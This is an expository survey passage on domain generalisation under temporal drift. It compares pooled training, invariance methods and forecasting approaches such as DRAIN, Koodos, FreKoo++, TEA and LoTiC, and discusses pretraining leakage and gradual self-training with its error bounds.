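For each data set, they held out one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. They used larger networks than most earlier papers and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images, except for the digits.

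Plain pooled training then beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared it with, by 0.8 points on rotated digits, 1.2 on PACS, 1.5 on VLCS and 2.0 on OfficeHome. Some of the gains earlier papers credited to special objectives may have come from better training in general. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that this doesn't refute the earlier work, since the rival methods might also improve with the same techniques.

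The table gives percentage accuracy on the unseen domain, averaged over all seven data sets, for three ways of choosing the settings. Mixup, the only new method here, trains on blended pairs of images from different domains.

| Method | Held-out data from all training domains | One whole training domain held out | Data from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (ERM) | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
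| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beats pooled training by more than one point in any column. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still calls this finding pivotal and credits it with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation.

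### Choosing settings without target data

Each column of the table relies on a different assumption. Choosing settings with held-out data from all the training domains assumes that the target resembles those domains. Holding out a whole domain assumes that the training domains and the target are drawn from the same population of domains. The last column uses feedback from the target, which the problem doesn't allow, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it only to show how much better the choice of settings could be.

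How the settings are chosen matters most on Coloured MNIST. IRM and pooled training were level when the settings were chosen on held-out training data, but when they were chosen on target data, IRM scored 70.2 per cent and pooled training 58.5 per cent. So IRM can find the stable cue, but accuracy on the training domains does little to show which settings make it do so. IRM's small lead in the last column also comes from this data set. On the other six, IRM averages about 1.8 points less than pooled training.

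Because periods have an order, we can also hold out only the latest one. This imitates the real task more closely than predicting the 1940s from the 1930s and 1950s, but it doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier fading-cue example, the fading cue was still more accurate in period 3. Every rule based on past accuracy would therefore choose the model that follows it, which is the wrong choice from period 6 onwards. Choosing the stable cue instead requires a belief about the future.

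### Re-evaluations with newer networks

Pooled training has mostly stayed ahead of the older invariance methods in later comparisons, but these no longer support the claim that nothing beats it. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed protocol on its five photographic and drawn data sets. They started from OpenCLIP, a network trained on some 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar features. They also split the test images by how similar the network's features for each image were to those for its class name before any further training.

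| Method | All test images | Close to class name | Far from class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP without further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Pooled training | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Weight averaging (MPA) | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes labelled target data | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Ordinary pooled training made the network six points worse than leaving it unchanged, presumably because it overwrote useful features. Two other methods, MPA and CLIPood, worked well. MPA averages the network's weights over the course of training, and CLIPood combines averaging with a penalty for moving away from the original network. Neither depends on making the training domains look alike. CORAL, the only alignment method in the comparison, scored slightly below pooled training. These results still support a narrower version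 of the sceptics' claim, that comparing the training domains with one another adds little.

*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) likewise summarises the literature as showing that many specialised methods do not consistently beat pooled training when settings are chosen fairly, while combining several models often helps a lot.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports even weaker results for invariance. On four DomainBed data sets with an older network, pooled training averages 59.8 per cent, CORAL 58.1, and DANN and IRM 52.2 each. On the same data sets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's figures average 60.4 for pooled training, 59.2 for DANN and 58.7 for IRM. DANN and IRM therefore trail pooled training by 7.6 points in the 2026 paper but by less than two in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's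 figures, a difference that probably reflects tuning more than the objectives. In the 2026 table, Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains, reaches 60.8. An optimiser called SAGM, which looks for solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights, reaches 61.9, as does pooled training with a newer network.

Some recent invariance methods do report gains. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) raises accuracy from 67.6 to 73.5 per cent over pooled training in one comparison, and by about 15 points when only 5 or 10 per cent of the training data have labels. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of roughly two to four points on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome with the pretrained part of the network frozen. With the whole network trained and photographs as the unseen PACS domain, the new method scored 95.0, pooled training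 95.1 and IRM 95.2. The paper explains that the pretrained network already handles photographs so well that the training objective hardly matters.

This is becoming a general problem with PACS. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained on the pooled data, using features from a large CLIP network, reaches 98.6 per cent accuracy, matching the best published result. Giving the classifier information about the target domain adds 1.4 points with a small DINOv2 network, 0.2 with a large one, and nothing with the large CLIP network.

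The "unseen" domains may also not be fully unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed for not addressing pretrained weights, which may leak information about the test domain. For example, web images used for pretraining include many sketches and cartoons. The leak would be more obvious for temporal drift, since a network pretrained on images from 2020 has already seen the "future" fashions that a 1971–2013 test set is meant to represent.

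### Benchmarks without a misleading cue

Researchers who favour invariance reply that these benchmarks don't test what their methods are for. Pooled training fails when it relies on a cue that later misleads. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives a small example in which pooled training scores 97 per cent on two training domains but 57 per cent on a third, because it puts most of its weight on unstable features. A method that avoids such cues has no advantage on a benchmark that contains none.

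Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a realistic case in which a model learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Such a model could miss the patients no doctor has diagnosed yet.

*Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from Coloured MNIST, the DomainBed data sets have no deliberate misleading cue, while Waterbirds and CelebA have one but no unseen domain. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on the new one, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shift which properly tests reliance on misleading cues can't show this pattern strongly, and finds that most of the leading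 benchmarks do.

In the fading-cue example, the model that uses the cue performs better than the other model in training and in period 4, so pooling would score better on a benchmark that ended there. By period 6, the other model performs better.

Averages can hide such reversals. On Coloured MNIST, the usual score averages over three held-out domains, and the link between colour and label reverses in only one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well on the other two and badly on the reversed one. Adding a fourth domain where colour matches the label 70 per cent of the time leaves the worst score far below the median, but adding one where colour is mostly reversed nearly closes the gap, because the training data then include a reversal.

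In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution do worse. A search for such groups will probably find some, but theirs sometimes made up more than half of the test set, so the result is hard to dismiss.

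The reply explains why pooled training does so well on PACS, but it doesn't establish that invariance methods would do better elsewhere. Coloured MNIST contains the kind of misleading cue these methods are built to resist, yet they only matched pooled training when settings were chosen on held-out data from all the training domains. When settings were chosen on a whole held-out training domain, MMD scored 42.6 per cent and IRM 36.3, against 34.2 for pooled training, but all three were below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), invariance methods significantly outperformed pooled training on medical data only when the misleading cue was so strong that the pooled model did worse than chance once the cue was reversed. Even then, they fell well short of a model trained on data without the cue. *Understanding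 Domain Generalization* (2024) identifies random label errors as another favourable condition, because they harm pooled training in ways that some of the specialised methods resist.

The benchmark criterion selects data sets on which accuracy in training no longer predicts later accuracy. Pooling is likely to fail on such data sets, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how common they are in practice.

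### A test that could separate the views

A fair test would need training domains in which the reliability of some cue visibly varies, and an unseen domain in which the cue has weakened enough to reverse the ranking of models. The later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, instead of artificially colouring digits. Researchers would have to choose all settings without data from the unseen domain, report the worst domain alongside the average, and use a network whose pretraining data end before the test period. They should also compare against weight averaging, because plain pooled training is no longer the strongest simple baseline.

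If invariance methods beat pooling under these conditions, sceptics could no longer claim that comparing domains adds little. If the methods only matched pooling, the missing cue could no longer explain the result, and the problem would be the methods themselves or the lack of any way to tune them. Measuring how often pooling fails in practice would require other data sets, not selected for a reversal.

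## The case for forecasting the drift

Pooled training, domain alignment and IRM ignore the order of the past years, so they cannot use a trend. Pooled training averages over all the data regardless of date, so swapping the dates of the 1935 and 1965 portraits would not change its result. Alignment compares every pair of training domains, and IRM adds up a risk and a penalty for each domain, so neither calculation depends on the order of the domains.

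Proponents of forecasting think that ignoring the order of the domains wastes the most useful information in temporal data. Hosseini, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting-based Temporal Domain Generalization*, give the example of a country whose population has been ageing for several years, so that demand for houses with many bedrooms keeps falling. A good model should price such a house lower next year than this year. If the years were in random order, a model could learn from the same sales only that prices vary.

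Adding a third period to the earlier one-parameter example shows how much this can increase the loss. The best values are now 1, 3 and 5, and the loss is still the squared distance from the best value.

| Best values, in order | Next value if the trend continues | Pooled answer | Latest value | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 7 | 3 (loss 16) | 5 (loss 4) | 7 (loss 0) |
| 5, 3, 1 | −1 | 3 (loss 16) | 1 (loss 4) | −1 (loss 0) |

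A learner that ignores order must return the same number in both rows, and any number other than 3 gives a loss above 16 in one of them. The forecaster gets both rows right, as long as the trend continues. In practice, the forecaster has to find the trend among thousands or millions of parameters. The main forecasting methods differ in what they extrapolate.

### Gradient interpolation

Giving the network the date as an extra input doesn't guarantee that it learns the trend. In the example, it could fit the past perfectly by outputting 1 throughout the first period, 3 throughout the second, and 5 throughout the third and every later period.

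*Gradient interpolation* (GI), a method from 2021, discourages this. As Bai and colleagues describe it, GI supervises the first-order Taylor expansion of the network. If $F(x,t)$ is the output for input $x$ at time $t$, the expansion from a nearby time $t-\delta$ is

$$F(x,t-\delta) + \delta\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial t}(x,t-\delta)$$

and training pushes this value, as well as $F(x,t)$ itself, towards the label at time $t$. The staircase has a slope of zero in period 2, so its expansion gives 3 for period 3 instead of 5. A network whose output rises by 2 per period gives the right value.

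GI therefore extrapolates the output along a straight line in time, which works only if the output changes almost linearly over the gap to the next period. Bai and colleagues object that GI has very limited ability to follow drift, because only its activation functions change with time. In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) put GI's fine-tuning time at 400 GPU hours per epoch, so they ran the full method only on two small data sets. On one of these, the yearbook portraits, GI averaged 96.4 per cent accuracy in later periods, against 88.5 per cent for pooled training.

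### Generating the next network

Bai and colleagues' own method, DRAIN, extrapolates all the weights of the network. It uses a second, recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what came before:

1. For each period, the recurrent network generates a full set of weights for the classifier from its memory and the previous weights.
2. The classifier uses these weights on that period's data, and training adjusts the recurrent network to lower the loss.
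3. The weights and the memory go into the next step.
4. After the last period, the recurrent network runs once more without data, and the operator deploys the weights it generates.

DRAIN requires the weights to follow a pattern that its recurrent network can learn from a handful of periods, though the pattern need not be linear. Bai and colleagues claim that such a forecast is possible for a time "not too far" in the future.

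A common test is Rotating 2-Moons, in which two crescent-shaped clouds of points, one for each class, turn by 18 degrees per period. *FreKoo++* reports an error of 3.2 per cent for DRAIN and 22.4 per cent for pooled training when the periods are evenly spaced. DRAIN does much worse when the periods are irregular and the test dates lie further ahead. For that version, *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 53.2 per cent for DRAIN and 13.5 per cent for pooled training. A DRAIN variant that accounts for the length of each gap still had an error of 46.2 per cent, and its boundary seemed to stop moving after a few steps. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because DRAIN is designed to predict one step ahead.

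### Continuous time and Koopman dynamics

Cai and colleagues replaced the steps with continuous time. Their method, Koodos, relies on *Koopman theory*, according to which a complicated nonlinear process can become linear in suitable coordinates, though there may have to be infinitely many of them. Koodos learns a finite approximation. One network compresses the classifier's weights $\theta$ into coordinates $z$, and another turns $z$ back into weights. In between, $z$ obeys a linear law with a learned matrix $K$:

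$$\frac{dz}{dt} = Kz, \qquad z(t) = e^{K(t-t_j)}\,z(t_j)$$

To forecast, Koodos starts from the nearest observed date $t_j$, moves $z$ forward to any later date, and converts the result back into weights. Training fits the classifiers, the compression and the matrix together, so the weights for different periods have to follow a path that the linear law can describe.

This requires $P(Y|X)$ to change smoothly, and Cai and colleagues prove that the best weights then change smoothly too. Their proof assumes that the network's predictions locally determine its weights, which is doubtful for most networks. In many, doubling the weights entering a hidden unit and halving those leaving it changes no predictions, so two nearly identical classifiers can have very different weights. The joint training may still find weights that change smoothly, but smooth drift in the data doesn't guarantee it.

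The eigenvalues of the matrix $K$ also show whether a forecast will stay stable. Each eigenvalue describes a component of the motion. Its imaginary part gives how fast the component cycles, and its real part gives how fast the component grows or decays. If a component is constant but its growth rate is estimated at 0.05 per period, its forecast will be 28 per cent too large after five periods and about twelve times too large after fifty.

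Koodos had this problem on Rotating 2-Moons. After training on 35 seconds of data, it predicted the next 15 seconds well, but its path left the expected spiral when Cai and colleagues extended the forecast much further. Some eigenvalues of $K$ had positive real parts. When they restricted $K$ to purely cyclical motion, the forecast lost no performance even 85 seconds ahead. But they could impose that restriction only because they already knew the data rotate.

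### Trends, cycles and noise

Only some changes in a model's weights are worth extrapolating. A shop's winter demand will probably return next year, but an odd week in March may not. FreKoo, the predecessor of FreKoo++, uses a Fourier transform to split the path of the weights over past periods into cycles of different lengths. It extrapolates the strongest cycles with a linear law like the one in Koodos and only smooths the rest. The periods have to be evenly spaced, and the user has to set the cutoff for strong cycles in advance.

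FreKoo++ removes both restrictions by writing the compressed weights as

$$z(t) = \mathrm{Re}\sum_k a_k\, e^{(\sigma_k + i\omega_k)t}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the growth rate of component $k$, $\omega_k$ its frequency and $a_k$ its size. Training learns all three, along with a weight between 0 and 1 that is high for slow, lasting components. In the forecast, these continue to the future date, while fast or short-lived components stay at their last observed values. A penalty discourages lasting components from growing.

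The paper proves that if no component grows, the error in the extrapolated part is at most

$$\varepsilon_b + B\,(t_s - t_T)\,\varepsilon_\lambda$$

where $\varepsilon_b$ is the error at the last observed date $t_T$, $\varepsilon_\lambda$ the total error in the growth rates and frequencies, $B$ a limit on the size of the components and $t_s$ the date of the forecast. The error can still add up. A cycle that turns by 18 degrees per period but has an estimated speed of 17 is off by 5 degrees after five periods and by 50 after fifty. The theorem also assumes that the true weights continue to follow the same components after $t_T$, so it covers a badly measured trend but not one that ends.

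The table compares these methods on data with irregular dates. The first three columns give percentage error, and the last gives the average error in estimating tropical cyclone intensity.

| Method | Rotating 2-Moons | Rotated digits | Yearbook portraits | Cyclones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 13.5 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| IRM | 15.6 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 18.0 |
| V-REx | 12.8 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 17.7 |
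| DRAIN | 53.2 | 59.1 | 10.5 | 23.6 |
| Koodos | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 16.4 |
| FreKoo++ | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 16.0 |

Koodos and FreKoo++ have lower errors than pooled training and the invariance methods in every column, but the gains are much smaller on portraits and cyclones than on the rotating moons. All the numbers except those for FreKoo++ are identical in the two papers, so the later paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier one's results.

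Forecasting can also do worse than pooled training, which ignores time. On ONP, a data set about the popularity of online news, *FreKoo++* reports errors of 36.4 per cent for GI and 38.3 for DRAIN, compared with 33.8 for pooled training and 31.1 for FreKoo++. On Elec2, a data set about electricity prices, the older FreKoo cut the error from 23.0 to 9.2 per cent, possibly because it looks for cycles and electricity prices have strong daily and seasonal ones.

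### Averaging models from past periods

Liu and colleagues take a more cautious approach with TEA (*temporal experts averaging*). They don't generate new weights, but use a forecast to decide how much to rely on each past period:

1. Train a base model on the pooled data.
2. Fine-tune it on one period at a time, from the latest to the earliest, with a penalty on large changes. Each period yields an "expert".
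3. Find the few directions in which the experts' weights differ most, and record each expert's position along them.
4. Extrapolate these positions to the future date with ARIMA, a standard method for forecasting time series.
5. Average the experts' weights, giving more weight to experts close to the predicted position.

If $d_i$ is the distance from expert $i$ to the predicted position and $d_{\max}$ the largest such distance, the expert's share is

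$$\alpha_i = \frac{(d_{\max}-d_i)^r}{\sum_j (d_{\max}-d_j)^r}$$

With experts at 1, 3 and 5 and a predicted position of 7, the distances are 6, 4 and 2. For $r=1$ the shares are 0, ⅓ and ⅔, and the average is 4.33. For $r=5$ the average rises to 4.94, and it can never exceed 5. Only the low-dimensional position has to follow a predictable path, but neighbouring experts also need similar network weights, because averaging very different networks usually gives a bad network.

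Liu and colleagues tested TEA on ordered and on shuffled training periods, so we can see how much of its gain comes from the order. The table gives average accuracy in later periods on the portraits and on FMoW, a collection of satellite images. DiWA is an averaging method that ignores dates.

| Method | Yearbook portraits | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 88.46 | 59.76 |
| DiWA | 95.36 | 60.77 |
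| TEA, periods shuffled | 95.47 | 60.85 |
| TEA, periods in order | 95.95 | 62.45 |

On the portraits, TEA gains 7.5 points over pooled training, but 7.0 of them remain after shuffling, so only 0.5 depend on the order. On FMoW, 1.6 of the 2.7 points depend on the order. Order therefore helps, but comparing TEA only with pooled training would greatly overstate the benefit of forecasting, at least on the portraits. Across the study's seven data sets, TEA averages 75.8 per cent, pooled training 72.7, IRM 69.2 and CORAL 68.1.

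### A small core that changes with time

Forecasting every weight becomes impractical with large pretrained networks. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to adapt such networks, freezes each weight matrix and learns a low-rank update $BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. But for a network of 66 million parameters, a version of Koodos that forecasts this update still has to train 466 million parameters of its own.

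*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* introduces LoTiC (low-rank time-varying core), which puts a small square matrix between the two factors:

$$\Delta W(t) = B\,F_t\,A, \qquad F_t = e^{tW}$$

LoTiC uses the same factors $B$ and $A$ in every period and extrapolates only the core $F_t$, which changes over time. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights and $r=8$, the full matrix has 589,824 numbers, the LoRA update has 12,288 and the core has 64. This works if the same directions of change remain sufficient in the future and the core keeps following one linear law. Letting $B$ or $A$ vary instead raised the error on the portraits from 9.3 per cent to between 33 and 52 per cent.

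The paper's Rotating 2-Moons experiment has 20 periods of 200 points each, the first 15 for training and the last five for testing. The table gives the average error over the five test periods, using DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters. The suffix "-LoRA" marks older methods that the LoTiC researchers adapted to forecast LoRA updates.

| Method | Error, per cent |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 18.5 |
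| Latest period only | 12.7 |
| TEA | 21.8 |
| DRAIN-LoRA | 21.4 |
| Koodos-LoRA | 11.9 |
| FreKoo-LoRA | 11.8 |
| LoTiC | 0.6 |

Koodos-LoRA fits the training periods as well as LoTiC and is still accurate one step ahead, but then its boundary stops turning, so its average error is close to that of a model trained only on the latest period. LoTiC's boundary keeps turning through all five steps. Its error is 2.4 per cent with a 600-million-parameter network and 0.9 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter one.

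This shows that a large network can learn a regular motion from 15 periods and continue it, which is a real achievement. But the test suits LoTiC unusually well. The drift is perfectly regular, and a matrix exponential can represent steady rotation exactly:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{tW} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega t & -\sin \omega t \\ \sin \omega t & \cos \omega t \end{pmatrix}$$

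The test data also rotate back towards the training data. By the last test period they have turned 342 degrees, which leaves them 18 degrees from their position in the first training period.

One useful feature, distance from the centre of rotation, doesn't change as the data rotate. In the usual construction, one crescent is half of a circle around that centre, so its points always lie about one unit away, while most points of the other crescent are nearer or further. A rough calculation for the amount of noise in this test suggests that a rule based on distance alone would be wrong about 9 per cent of the time in every period, which is much worse than LoTiC but better than every other method in the table. The failures of the other methods therefore don't show that the problem requires a forecast.

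The researchers also ran the comparisons themselves. Cai is the first author of both the Koodos and the LoTiC papers, so he presumably knew how to adapt Koodos. Still, Koodos had an error of 2.8 per cent in its original form, on a different version of the moons dataset. The 11.9 per cent error may be due more to the difficulty of forecasting a whole LoRA update than to Koopman dynamics.

### Natural drift and the choice of network

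On natural data, LoTiC's advantage ranges from large to negligible. The paper uses three datasets, each split into earlier years for training and later years for testing: the portraits (1930–1969, then 1970–2013), HuffPost headlines (2012–2015, then 2016–2018) and titles of arXiv papers (2007–2016, then 2017–2022). The table gives percentage error. Incremental fine-tuning updates one model on each period in turn, without forecasting.

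| Data and network | Pooled training | Incremental fine-tuning | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, DINOv2-B | 13.8 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Portraits, DINOv2-L | 12.5 | 10.9 | 6.1 |
| HuffPost, DistilBERT | 29.2 | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| HuffPost, Qwen3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 27.9 |
| HuffPost, LLaMA-3 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| arXiv, DistilBERT | 54.1 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| arXiv, Qwen3 | 53.2 | 54.5 | 48.4 |
| arXiv, LLaMA-3 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.6 |

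With the larger DINOv2 network, LoTiC makes half as many errors on the portraits as pooled training does, even though some of the test portraits date from more than 40 years after the last training year. This is the best evidence that forecasting can work on real drift. The form of the forecast also matters, because replacing the matrix exponential with a recurrent network raised the smaller DINOv2 network's error from 9.3 to 12.9 per cent, not far below the 13.8 per cent of pooled training.

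On HuffPost, the choice of network matters more than the method. Replacing DistilBERT with LLaMA-3 lowers the error of pooled training by 9.9 points, while LoTiC lowers it by at most 2.8 points for any one network. News topics often change because of sudden events, so they have less of a trend to extrapolate than hairstyles do. On arXiv with LLaMA-3, plain incremental fine-tuning performs best. When LLaMA-3 had to continue news stories from 2018–2021, LoTiC raised the overlap with the real next sentence (ROUGE-L) from 12.2 to 14.3.

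### Networks that have already seen the future

Pretrained weights may leak information about the test period here, as they may on DomainBed. All the test years end by 2022, but Meta released LLaMA-3 in 2024, after training it on a huge amount of public web text that very probably included writing from those years. DINOv2, from 2023, learned from web images collected long after the last yearbook portrait.

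Such feedback would usually be unlabelled inputs, such as headlines about events in 2017. For arXiv papers, it could also include labels, since the site's public pages show each paper's subject next to its title.

Despite leakage, comparisons between methods on the same network still have some value, because every method starts from the same pretrained weights. But leakage makes the future look easier to predict than it was, and it can distort the size of LoTiC's advantage. If the network already learned the later vocabulary in pretraining, there is less drift left to forecast, which might be one reason LoTiC gains so little with LLaMA-3 on HuffPost. The larger gain on news stories doesn't fit this explanation, and a bigger network may just need less help with headlines.

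The arXiv result with DistilBERT is cleaner because that network dates from 2019 and can't have been trained on titles from 2020–2022, which are half of the test years. LoTiC beats pooled training on arXiv by an average of 2.3 points over all six years.

### When a trend breaks

As with the fading cue, a forecast can be less accurate than simply using the latest value. In the one-parameter example, the latest value was 5 and the forecast was 7. The forecast is closer only if the true next value is above 6, which means the trend continues at more than half its previous pace. If the value stays at 5, the forecast has a loss of 4 and the latest value has none. If it turns back to 3, the forecast has a loss of 16 and the latest value has a loss of 4. If 7 and 3 are the only possible outcomes, the forecast has the lower expected loss only when 7 is more than 75 per cent likely.

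This problem grows with distance, and a sensible response is to damp the trend. Suppose that in each period it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that it never resumes once it has stopped. For squared loss, the best forecast five periods ahead is then

$$5 + 2\,(0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^4 + 0.8^5) \approx 10.4$$

whereas a straight line gives 15. However far ahead one looks, the damped forecast stays below 13. The 80 per cent has to come from knowledge of the subject, because three values on a line say very little about how long such lines last.

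Some methods limit the damage in similar ways. TEA stays within the range of its past experts, and FreKoo++ discourages growth and freezes the short-lived components. Checking the eigenvalues of Koodos can show that a forecast will eventually diverge on its own, but not that the drift is about to change direction.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TEA can't guarantee performance under abrupt shifts. They present the shuffled experiment as a simulation of such shifts, and TEA's accuracy remained close to DiWA's. But shuffling removes the trend from the training data, and a clear trend that then reverses is more dangerous. They came closer to testing that case when they reversed the experts' shares. Accuracy fell to 82.95 per cent on the portraits, 5.5 points below pooled training, and to 77.0 per cent on rotated digits, about 15 points below.

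Holding out the latest period, as one can when choosing settings, shows whether a forecast would have beaten reusing the previous model. By the two-futures argument, this test can't reveal that a trend will end next year, and the first evidence of a break comes from the new period itself.

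## What feedback from the new period adds

Advocates of waiting for feedback think the one-attempt problem is often the wrong one to solve, because the first data from a new period usually arrive soon after deployment. An advertising system receives data within a day or so on which adverts people clicked. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) lists ageing sensors, changing road conditions for self-driving cars, and brain-machine interfaces, whose neural signals change within a day. All of these systems keep receiving inputs from the new period, even if nobody labels them.

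A few labels from the new period can answer questions that past data leaves open. In period 16 of the fading-cue example, cue B agrees with the label 20 per cent of the time if its decline continues and 90 per cent if it recovers. The first fifteen periods don't show which will happen, but an operator with ten labelled examples from period 16 can almost always tell. If the operator concludes that B has recovered when it agrees with at least six of the ten labels, and that its decline has continued otherwise, the conclusion is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time in either case. An operator who can wait for ten labels therefore doesn't have to choose in advance between relying on the trend and relying on the stable cue.

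### What inputs, labels and streams reveal

Unlabelled inputs arrive first, because the model needs them to make its predictions. In this example, if cue A is still right 75 per cent of the time, A and B agree in 70 per cent of cases when B has recovered and in 35 per cent when it hasn't, so the operator can detect the recovery without labels.

But the cues would also agree in 70 per cent of cases if both had reversed, with A right 25 per cent of the time and B right 10 per cent. The inputs would look the same, so only labels could distinguish the two cases. The two-futures argument likewise holds when feedback is unlabelled, because its two futures have identical inputs and opposite labels.

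Labels from the new period usually arrive later than the inputs. A click label arrives within seconds, but a hospital must wait until the follow-up period ends to learn that a patient did not return. Once labels arrive, they show the model's errors directly, including those caused by concept shift.

A continuing stream of inputs and labels also lets the operator check how well each forecast turned out and correct the model after a mistake.

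### Gradual self-training

Kumar and colleagues studied how far unlabelled inputs alone can take a model. Their method, *gradual self-training*, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on labelled data from the source period.
2. When inputs from the next period arrive, let the classifier label them. These guesses are known as *pseudo-labels*.
3. Train a new classifier on the inputs and their pseudo-labels.
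4. Repeat for each later period, always starting from the latest classifier.

Suppose every input is a single number. Class 0 starts at 0, class 1 starts at 2, and both move up by 0.6 per period. A classifier puts its boundary halfway between the classes.

| Period | Class 0 | Class 1 | Original boundary | Boundary retrained every period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
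| 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1 | 2.2 |

By period 2, the original boundary assigns everything to class 1. Self-training directly on period 2 can't repair this, because every pseudo-label is the same. But the original boundary still labels everything in period 1 correctly, so retraining there moves the boundary to 1.6, which also classifies period 2 correctly. This works because each step of 0.6 is smaller than the *margin*, the distance of 1 between the boundary and the nearest example.

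Retraining also requires something to move the classifier's boundary, since the old boundary already fits all the pseudo-labels it produced. Kumar and colleagues use regularisation, which limits the size of the weights and so favours a boundary far from both classes. Without it, accuracy fell from 84 to 77 per cent on the yearbook portraits and from 88 to 46 per cent on rotating digits.

The portrait experiment used labelled images from 1905–1935, unlabelled images from 1935–1969, and a target period of 1969–1973. The original classifier was 98 per cent accurate on held-out portraits from its own years and 75 per cent accurate on the target. Self-training directly on the target raised this to 77 per cent, and gradual self-training raised it to 84 per cent. In temporal domain generalisation, the portraits from 1935–1969 would also have labels, so these results aren't fairly comparable with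 those of methods that use those labels. They do suggest how much accuracy an operator could gain in the years after the labels run out.

### How errors build up over many steps

Errors in the pseudo-labels can compound. Let $s$ be the size of one shift as a fraction of the margin, with $s < 1$. Kumar and colleagues prove that one step of self-training gives

$$L_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-s}\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha^* + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

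where $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples and $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier could reach in the new period. The loss here is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a correct one outside the margin, and in between for a correct one inside it.

The factor $2/(1-s)$ is at least 2, so the bound grows exponentially over $T$ steps. With a starting loss of 0.01, it exceeds 1 after six steps and no longer guarantees anything. They also construct a case in which the actual loss doubles every two steps until it reaches one half, however many unlabelled examples are available. But if the classes are perfectly separable and unlabelled data are unlimited, a classifier that starts without errors never makes any.

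Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows only linearly:

$$\varepsilon_T \;\le\; \varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error in the source period and $\Delta$ the average distance between neighbouring periods, so that $T\Delta$ is the total length of the path. The bound implies a best number of steps: too few waste the intermediate data, and each extra step adds some sampling error.

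This is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that adapting is better than not adapting. Wang, Li and Zhao also prove that any fixed classifier's error differs between two domains by at most a constant times the distance between them. The direct distance from source to target can't exceed the length of the path, so a classifier that never adapts satisfies a bound of the same form. The case for adapting still rests on the margin argument and the experiments.

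The margin argument requires the share of each class to stay constant and the examples of each class to move by less than the margin. It doesn't require $P(Y|X)$ to stay fixed, so self-training can follow some concept shift without labels. In the small example, an input of 1.5 belongs to class 1 at first and to class 0 by period 2. But if a phrase in a title comes to mean something else while the titles look the same, self-training will keep assigning labels based on the old meaning.

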